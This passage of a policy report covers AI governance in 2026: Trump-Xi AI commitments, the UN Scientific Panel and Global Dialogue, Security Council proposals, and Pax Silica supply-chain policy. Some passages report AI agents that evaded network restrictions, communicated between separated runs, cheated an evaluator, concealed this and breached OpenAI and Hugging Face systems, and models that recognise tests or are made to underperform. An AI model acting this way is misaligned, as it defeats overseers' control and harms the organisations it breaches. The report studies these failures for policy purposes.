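Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. His wording, as quoted by AsiaOne, varied during the interview. At one point he said humans had to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile. Later he said only that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. An army could follow this narrower version and still let software choose every target once the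 operation began.

The Chinese accounts do not confirm either version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's claim, but it is a general principle that Xi had also stated in September, and Xinhua presents it as his view, not as something the leaders agreed. A longer Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump favoured more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Neither report mentions military decisions.

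China has confirmed a promise of this kind before. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed, in words both sides had approved, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise Bessent described covers far more than that one decision, but his is the only account of it, and he runs the Treasury rather than the armed forces. China may have chosen not to publicise it. Until the Chinese government or the Pentagon repeats the promise, it is safest to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

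More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Checking compliance would be very difficult because an inspector can't tell from a drone's hardware whether a person approved its last attack, and neither country would let the other's officers read its command logs.

The evidence for "minimum guardrails" is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an article on a financial news site, traces the phrase to Trump's interview with NBC. It appears to give some of his remarks in translation, so his exact words are uncertain. Trump said that he and Xi were both very interested in the subject and that at least minimal guardrails would be good, but that they had not discussed a definition. His remarks describe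 a shared attitude but give officials in either country nothing to carry out.

It is also unclear whether the governments kept to their timetable. They had promised another round of the AI dialogue by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi discussed AI there, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua described the conversation as a round of the dialogue, and neither is on record as mentioning the incident channel.

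### Trump's objection to global rules

The two leaders describe the purpose of their AI talks differently. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Roytburg reports, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to develop and manage AI for good. They differed again in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

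The American government has tried to reconcile the channel with Trump's view. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States supports dialogue with other countries but that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A channel easily meets this condition because it doesn't limit what anyone may build. Defining which incidents must be reported would be more difficult, because an agreed list would be a small international rule that companies would have to help their governments follow.

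Xi's calls for cooperation also serve Chinese interests. He said in Washington that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Roytburg notes that looser controls on American chips were among Xi's main requests that week, and the United States tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China may sincerely want to coordinate on safety and still use the subject to argue for better access to technology.

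These differences rule out an ambitious treaty for now, but perhaps not a better channel for incident warnings. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) describes a sweeping agreement to slow AI as unlikely, but identifies a possible opening for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks. An incident channel fits that opening well because both governments can want early warning of an accident even when they disagree on other issues.

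### The next meeting, in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. Trade will probably take up most of their time. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and that their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Chen told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides may want to begin with something easy. The G20 itself is unlikely to make up for a lack of progress on AI between the two countries, because the United States has asked it not to govern AI.

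In Shenzhen the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua, and that plan could include the channel's details. By 6 December neither government appeared to have announced a contact office, a definition of an incident or a first test of the line. A test message would not commit either leader to any rule, and the Americans and Soviets sent one within about ten weeks of signing their memorandum.

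## What the United Nations panel and dialogue produce

The United States and China can set up an incident channel on their own, but a runaway AI agent could do damage in any country. Most governments belong to neither the Network nor the G7, but all of them can discuss AI at the United Nations (UN). In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel to assess the evidence and the Global Dialogue for states to discuss policy.

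### How the two bodies fit together

The General Assembly set up both bodies by consensus in resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Panel must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Dialogue. It may also publish shorter thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. According to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, in Geneva or New York.

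Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make or enforce rules. The Panel must not tell governments which policy to choose, and it must leave out military AI. This excludes autonomous weapons, one of the most divisive subjects in the field, but many of the risks the Panel does study, such as cyberattacks, are hard to classify as civilian or military.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the Panel's 40 seats. The UN Secretary-General proposed 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality. The United States and China have two members each, and Russia and Iran one each. The members come from universities, companies and civil society, serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. In March they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize,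 as co-chairs.

UN staff organise the Panel's work, but the UN does not review or approve its findings. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which takes a long time but means they can't easily disown the text later. The AI Panel can publish faster and more freely, but governments can ignore it more easily. Bodies of this kind lose authority if they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

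### The preliminary report

The Panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. It calls the report preliminary, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The report reflects a broad consensus, but no member has to endorse every point.

The main argument in the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The report uses benchmark scores to show how quickly AI is advancing. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel also cites a study that found the length of software tasks AI agents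 can complete doubles every four to seven months.

Methods for testing models have not kept up. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft go through independent assessment, whereas for AI "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel also lists problems that the Network's members met in their work, such as models that have memorised the answers or recognise when they are being tested. It adds that a person could instruct a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. A company could in principle do this to stay below its own threshold.

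The Panel describes three responses, each with a weakness:

| Response | What it involves | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in working environments | The model carries out tasks instead of answering fixed questions | Expensive to build, and few organisations have invested enough |
| Interpretability | Researchers look inside the model for signs of dangerous behaviour | Outside evaluators need deeper access to closed models |
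| Monitoring after release | Developers and others track real use and incidents | No common standard for analysing usage data, and little view of models that people download |

These are options, since the Panel may not make recommendations. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs defended this limit by arguing that advice would politicise the Panel's work. The limit is hard to keep in practice. Most readers would see advice in the report's statements that "proactive investment is needed" to include more of the world's languages and that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries.

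### The briefs on agents and on capacity

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was published on 21 September 2026 and is about the breach of Hugging Face's systems. According to the brief's page, between May and July AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator and attempted to conceal this. They broke into some systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, and nobody was guiding them step by step.

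The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three conditions were present in this case. The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it warns that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

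*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the Panel's brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects the well-tested remedy of corporate liability. It also objects to the Panel's lack of transparency. The first charge is only partly fair. The press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the two explanations are compatible, since a badly behaved agent does more harm in a badly secured test. But the critics are right that blaming training suggests a need for more research, while blaming poor oversight suggests that someone should be held liable. The Panel will find it easier to discuss research because it is not allowed to recommend policy.

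The Panel also observed that AI failures cross borders and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This is a stronger reason for international reporting than general appeals to cooperation. If five countries each see one odd failure of the same agent, they may each miss a pattern that would be obvious to someone with all five reports.

The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* followed in November. According to the brief, the Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, for example through specialised tools for health and farming. It also found that users can bypass safeguards more easily in some languages with little training data. Countries can check this themselves with test questions that native speakers help to write. This is cheaper than building a model, and it would have helped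 the Network in its Telugu and Swahili tests.

### Two reports and one scientist

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a series of international reports on AI risks before the Panel existed. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the Panel.

| | Scientific Panel's preliminary report | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
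|---|---|---|
| Mandate | UN General Assembly | Governments at the Bletchley summit |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Authors | 40 appointed members | More than 100 experts |
| Role of governments | The General Assembly appoints the members | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser |
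| Control over the text | The Panel | The experts |
| Formal audience | All UN members, at the Dialogue | The summit governments |

The two reports have similar findings on risk. Participants in the Brookings meeting noted that both cover disrupted labour markets, biological threats, cyberattacks, deepfake harassment and threats to personal autonomy. Both also identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The Panel spends much more of its report on who has computing power, skills and models in their own language.

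The two summarise much of the same research and share a leader, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It still has some political value, because a government that distrusts a report commissioned at a British summit may find it harder to dismiss similar findings from a panel that the General Assembly appointed.

### What the co-chairs recorded in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 UN members. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports 163 country delegations, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. Other counts are as high as nearly 170 states and 4,200 participants. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting and published their summary in September. The summary is their own account of the discussion, so it does not bind the governments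 that spoke.

The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so they need investment and cooperation.
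- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and national approaches should be able to work together.

The co-chairs' four points offer little on safe and secure AI. None calls for testing before release, a shared threshold or a common definition of an incident. The last point comes closest to common standards, but the co-chairs' term "interoperable" could mean anything from shared vocabulary to full acceptance of one another's tests.

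Individual participants were more specific. Costa Rica proposed what it called "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 Dialogue, according to a United Nations transcript. Countries would first agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and methods for testing in several languages. Later they would work towards recognising one another's tests, audits and certificates. A developer whose model had passed a test in Singapore, say, would not have to repeat it in Costa Rica. This would help small countries most, since they have few evaluators. But in the Network's first exercise, three institutes got different scores from the same model on the same test, which suggests that mutual recognition would take a lot of preparation.

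Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, the head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the dialogue's theme of safe and secure AI. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), which they wrote together, calls for companies to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. It also calls for a common baseline for safety, built from existing texts that include the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code. That would be quicker than starting afresh, but neither the commitments nor the code sets a shared threshold, so someone would still have to negotiate the thresholds, which are the hardest part.

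The co-chairs acknowledged that states still disagree on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

Some of the apparent agreement is doubtful too. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reviews the statements that states made in Geneva and finds that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. A government can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it, so this doesn't prove that the third area of convergence is false, but it does suggest that the co-chairs were generous in describing it.

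The same scholars found very little in the statements about a forum that could keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. They thought access to AI technology was the only recurring theme that could produce real commitments. This fits the consultations before the meeting, in which governments put capacity first.

### The American position

The United States has supported discussion at the UN but little beyond it. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the Panel's members. The two American members sit on the Panel as individuals. The American speaker in Geneva stressed adoption, growth and "liberty-preserving" uses of AI, while the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

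American resistance is understandable because American companies build many of the leading models. Common rules would fall heavily on them, while most of the governments voting on the rules have no such company at risk. Because so many leading developers are American, other countries also lose when the United States stays out. A testing standard that the United States rejected could still shape what other governments buy, but it would give them little influence over how American developers test their models before release. Participants in the Brookings meeting agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances.

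### Proposals to the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes proposals from four invited experts and executives but reports no decision by the Council.

Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared mechanism for reporting them, and international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design. This is policy advice, which the Panel he co-chairs had carefully left out of its brief two days earlier. He is free to give his own views, but governments that dislike them may become more suspicious of the Panel.

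Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and assessing their risks. He also proposed fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share newly found weaknesses. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. According to the Panel's report, reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could meet this standard for such systems today.

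Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to assess frontier models and verify that others keep their promises. He wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, so the ban would be easy to support but would add little on its own. The convention has no inspection system, so a new agreement would be most useful if it included the verification Amodei described.

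Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted companies to be required to share the full records of what their agents did, which is understandable after the breach of his own company's systems. A complete record can show how an attack began, but it could also help someone repeat it, a risk noted in Canada's advice to evaluators. A sensible compromise might be to give the full record to the victim and government investigators, and publish a shorter version. Delangue also argued for more open-source AI, which would benefit his company's business.

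All four speakers wanted better incident reporting, including the three who run companies that would have to do it. Their support removes one of the usual objections, though it doesn't make the idea popular with governments. Two days later, the White House announced the incident channel with China, which serves only those two countries.

### China's own organisation

China takes part in the UN talks and is also building an alternative. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi promoted it later that year at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI capability rather than as an exclusive club.

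By August 2026 WAICO had a signed founding agreement and a tentative headquarters in Shanghai, and Chinese officials said they were speeding up work to set it up. China's state planning agency also published an action plan for AI cooperation at the July conference where the agreement was signed. The plan covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

For model evaluation, a smaller Chinese initiative may matter more. In July a government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. China is outside the Network, so this could produce a second set of test methods. Governments would then have trouble comparing a Chinese score with a British one.

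WAICO offers help with capacity, which is what most governments at the UN asked for first. If it delivers that help, for example by providing computing power or training, it could draw attention away from the Dialogue. But it has only 29 signatories, compared with the 163 delegations in Geneva. Participants in the Brookings meeting also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would together push countries into two camps.

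### The consultations before New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. They must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. This is harder than their predecessors' task, because co-chairs can write a summary by themselves, but governments must accept the wording of common understandings. These understandings will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both the Panel and the Dialogue.

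It is not clear how the Panel's evidence will reach these consultations. The Panel has to present its report at the Dialogue, but Finlay points out that its work has no formal route into the negotiations before then. A presentation in May could come too late to change a text that diplomats had discussed for months. A simple remedy would be to let the co-chairs ask the Panel for a short brief on each disputed point. The Dialogue's future is also uncertain because its mandate covers only one more meeting, while the Panel's members serve three-year terms.

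The main argument for the UN talks is that they include countries that other talks leave out. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. People in these countries use the same models and may have weaker protection against misuse. Several participants in the Brookings meeting thought Geneva was these governments' first real chance to influence the direction of the talks. These governments also have information that others need, such as how safeguards fail in their countries' languages.

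The UN process is slow. The General Assembly will hold its review 25 months after it created the two bodies. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, it will grow by a factor of about 12 to 76 in that period. Longer tasks don't translate directly into greater danger, and the trend may not hold. But a text that governments drafted with 2025's systems in mind could be badly out of date by the time they agree on it.

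The delay affects the diplomacy more than the science. The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach about two months after the breach ended, which is fast for an international body. Governments waited the same two months just for a summary of what they had said in Geneva. For now, the Panel is the more useful of the two bodies, especially to countries without their own AI institute.

One speaker at the Brookings meeting compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing bodies without creating new rules. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident would suit that role. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions, and an international one would test whether the American government objects to all global rules or only to those that would slow its companies down.

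## How Pax Silica tries to secure chips, minerals and infrastructure

Most governments at the UN talks wanted better access to AI, and access depends on chips, minerals and electricity that a few countries control. Pax Silica, a group the United States founded in December 2025, tries to make this supply chain harder to disrupt. Its members have agreed on principles and some definitions, but its main projects are still plans.

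### One chip from the mine to the data centre

Companies in perhaps a dozen countries work on a processor that Nvidia designs in California for a data centre in Texas. At several stages, a single country or company could cut off the supply.

The processor is mostly silicon. Manufacturers melt the silicon in crucibles of exceptionally pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene closed the mines for a few weeks in 2024, but the chip industry had enough stock to carry on. Gallium, which goes into power supplies and communications chips that a data centre needs, is a bigger worry because China produces nearly all of the world's supply. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023, banned sales to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025.

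Japanese companies make about half of the world's silicon wafers and most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use to print circuits on them. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Both countries later became founding members of Pax Silica, so relying on a supplier inside the group can also be risky.

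Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. ASML buys the mirrors for them from a single German firm, Zeiss. Most of the machines that make AI processors are in TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC has started production in Arizona, but a blockade of Taiwan would still cut off most of the world's supply of AI processors. These processors also need fast memory, which comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one.

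Another factory then builds the processor into a server. Many of the servers in American data centres come from Mexico, which is not a member of Pax Silica. The last obstacle at the data centre is often electricity, because a large transformer can take years to arrive.

| Stage | Who could stop the flow | What Pax Silica offers |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | China, for gallium and many rare earths | A proposed fund for mining and refining |
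| Wafers and chemicals | Japan | Political cooperation with Japan, a founding member |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML and the Dutch government | Cooperation on enforcing national export rules |
| Chip production | TSMC and anyone able to blockade Taiwan | A planned industrial hub in the Philippines |
| Shipping | Ports and customs authorities on the route | A cargo scheme that would start in Panama |
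| Data centre | Suppliers of electricity and transformers | Partnerships with energy-rich members such as Qatar |

The group can prepare for a gallium shortage more easily than for a shortage of advanced processors. The world uses only hundreds of tonnes of gallium a year, so governments can stockpile it while a new refinery is built. Advanced processors can't be stockpiled for long because they soon become outdated, and a new factory takes several years to build. Taiwan is therefore the most serious weak point, and Pax Silica has done the least about it. Taiwan takes part as an observer but does not appear among the signatories.

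### How the group grew

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration on 12 December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026 and India in February. The European Union, Germany and several Latin American countries signed in June. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August.

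Other totals differ slightly. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counted 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after the June summit. There has also been confusion about the status of the Netherlands, which took part from the beginning without signing. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported that an American official announced it as a new signatory in June.

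The United States has built such coalitions before, including a 2018 partnership on digital infrastructure and the Minerals Security Partnership of 2022, according to Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Pax Silica tries to cover the whole supply chain at once. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads it, told the Hudson Institute in early 2026 that the work would consist of membership, policy and projects.

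Pax Silica has done best so far at recruiting members. All seven founders are important to the chip industry or to AI research, though some later members, such as El Salvador, play a much smaller part in either. Bean reports criticism that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it includes, since Canada and Mexico are not members, but he still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. The inconsistency does seem to be a weakness, because Canada produces many of the minerals the group wants but attends only as an observer.

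### What signing commits a government to

The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is barely two pages long. Its signatories "recognize" that reliable supply chains are indispensable, "believe" in mobilising private industry, and encourage joint work on everything from refining minerals to frontier AI models. They come closest to an obligation when they "intend" to strengthen security cooperation, including through "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. The text sets no budget or deadline and does not require any signatory to buy, sell or block anything.

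The signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply, and all five countries have since joined Pax Silica. Even with its cautious wording, the promise of access gives governments whose chip supply has depended on a decision in Washington an obvious reason to want to be trusted partners.

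The European Union gave broader reasons for signing. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites better coordination among allies and new opportunities for European business, and presents signing as a contribution to the Union's own technological sovereignty. Some European policymakers had doubted the sovereignty claim because they worried that membership would make it harder for the Union to set its own rules on exports and semiconductors. The declaration does not oblige the Union to follow American policy, but it could make refusing more awkward.

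### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, the United States also launched a separate text on AI policy, which officials and analysts call the Declaration on AI Opportunity or the AI Opportunity Statement. ITIF counts 35 countries as supporters, more than have signed Pax Silica's founding declaration, so a government can support this text without joining Pax Silica.

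The statement concerns wider access to AI, faster development and use, and the digital infrastructure this requires. According to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), Helberg summed up its message by saying that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Pax Silica's leaders therefore place few limits on what companies build and much stricter limits on who may buy the hardware. These positions are consistent if the main danger is that a rival gets ahead, but harder to reconcile if it comes from the models themselves.

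### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a longer text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Reports that mention nine countries usually leave out the United States.

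The ten were also the first to sign the founding declaration, and they signed the newer text at a meeting called the Pax Silica Founders Retreat. Most of the group's members have therefore not signed the newer text. 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an AI-generated item on a Chinese financial news site, stated that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within the week. A Chinese state newspaper still counted the United States and nine others as signatories on 25 November, and the four expected signatures remained unconfirmed on 6 December. Without the Netherlands and Germany, the declaration leaves out the home countries of ASML and Zeiss.

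The text defines two kinds of asset the signatories want to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

| | Sensitive technology | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| What it includes | Goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capability | Ports, terminals, transport, communications, logistics, energy networks and digital platforms |
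| The danger | Theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile actor | Disruption, damage, hostile control or exposure of data |
| The harm that counts | Military or intelligence advantage, undue economic leverage, or a risk to national or economic security | Serious harm to the economy or to essential services |
| An example | The design of a chipmaking machine | The software that schedules a port's cranes |

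The definitions are broad. "Undue economic leverage" would cover gallium, which is a risk mainly because one country controls the supply, but it could also cover many ordinary products with few suppliers. The definitions describe what makes something sensitive, and each government has to decide which products qualify. Two signatories could therefore accept the same definition and disagree about a particular chip.

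Illicit transfer is one of the main problems the declaration addresses. Suppose a company in one member country sells 200 AI servers to a buyer in another, and the buyer secretly passes them on to a customer that neither government would have approved. The seller's government may know who bought the servers and the buyer's government may know where they went, but neither can trace the whole route alone. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national policies against "undue access, influence or control". To catch the buyer, the two governments would also need to share customs records quickly and have laws that allow it.

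The founding declaration already supported cooperation on enforcement in nearly the same words. The definitions are newer, and so is the proposal for five working groups. Their subjects are:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

Helberg had promised working groups in early 2026, so the group took most of a year just to propose them. The fourth subject probably refers to protected industrial zones like the one in the Philippines. The first two concern growth more than security. They may help keep members interested, but could also take time from the harder work on enforcement.

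The declaration has no legal force and places no obligations on companies. It also imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The State Department described it as giving the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". Ten governments now share that baseline, but whether anyone acts on it will depend largely on the working groups.

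### How the American chip restrictions differ

On 16 November, the day after the signing, the United States tightened its export controls on chips. Export controls are national rules that require a licence to sell listed technology abroad or forbid the sale. The two events are legally separate, although their timing makes them look like parts of one agreement.

The US Commerce Department defines controlled chips by technical characteristics, such as processing speed. A company that wants to export one to a restricted destination applies for a licence, and officials consider who will use the chip and for what. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison.

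| | San Francisco Declaration | American export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ten governments together | The American government alone |
| Who has to obey | Nobody | Exporters, including some foreign ones |
| What is covered | Broad kinds of technology and infrastructure | Products with listed technical characteristics |
| Penalty | None | Fines, loss of export rights or prison |
| How it changes | A new agreement | A new American rule |

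American controls also apply to some foreign goods. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with certain American software or machines can need an American licence. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses these tools, the US government can restrict TSMC's sales without asking Taiwan or any Pax Silica member.

But this power has limits, which are the best argument for coordination. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell some machines that their American competitors could not. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, after months of negotiation. A working group that let governments plan such controls together could shorten the delay between one country's restrictions and another's, which gives buyers time to stock up.

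Coordination may be less attractive to the partners. Dutch officials and companies worry that further restrictions would hurt ASML, which has sold many of its older machines to China. American rules can also change quickly. In April 2025 the government in effect stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and that summer it allowed sales again. A partner that had imposed a matching ban in May would have lost business for a policy that Washington soon dropped. The San Francisco Declaration does not require the United States to consult its partners before such a change.

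### A faster route through Panama

Helberg announced Pax Pass at the June summit as a way to move valuable AI goods across borders faster. *US Unveils PaxPass for AI Goods at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) reported a commitment of $50 million. The scheme would start in Panama, whose canal and free-trade zone handle a lot of cargo bound for other countries.

In August the State Department invited applications to build what appears to be the same system, under the name Silicon Highway. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) describes its main parts as cryptographic verification of shipments, AI-assisted risk assessment and faster processing for qualifying cargo. The design is up to the applicants, but it might work as follows.

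A manufacturer sends a crate of servers with a digital description of its contents. The description carries a cryptographic signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. When the crate reaches Panama, software checks the signature and compares the description with the cargo manifest, customs declaration and shipping records. If everything matches and the shipper has a good history, the crate moves on quickly. If the weight is wrong or the buyer is unknown, a customs officer opens the crate.

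The signature proves that nobody has changed the description since the manufacturer signed it, but not that the description was true or that the crate still holds the same servers. The system therefore needs officers who open crates, seals that are hard to copy, or both. It also cannot track servers after delivery, when much illegal resale takes place.

Risk assessment can also flag many more legal shipments than illegal ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 shipments are illegal, and that the software flags 90% of these but also 2% of the legal ones. It flags 90 illegal shipments and 0.02 × 99,900, or about 2,000, legal ones, so only about 4% of the flagged shipments are illegal. This is still far better than inspecting shipments at random, which would find about one illegal shipment in a thousand. But inspections would delay about 2,000 legal shipments, and honest shippers who could not correct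 a mistake in their records might face a delay every time.

Bureaucracy Times also asks how the scheme would treat companies that fail to qualify as trusted shippers. A large manufacturer can handle the paperwork, but a small one might lose customers because its goods arrive later. Customs decisions would remain subject to national law, so the software would advise officers but have no legal authority to reject cargo. The State Department has left the technical standard to the applicants. If the winner chose a proprietary format, other ports might have to buy from the same company to join.

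The money is less certain than the June announcement implied. The invitation allowed up to three awards of up to $50 million each, but the State Department proposed to commit at most $50 million in total, for Panama and any later expansion. The public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0, which may be a clerical matter. Applicants had only eight days to apply, from 12 to 20 August, although companies that had followed the June summit could have started earlier. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to verify a winner, a payment or the start of operations, though it noted that an unsuccessful search does not prove that no award exists.

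### The proposed fund

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. It hoped private investors and other countries' sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or how much the department had spent. Congress has to provide the money, and officials have to commit it to a particular project, before any of it is paid out.

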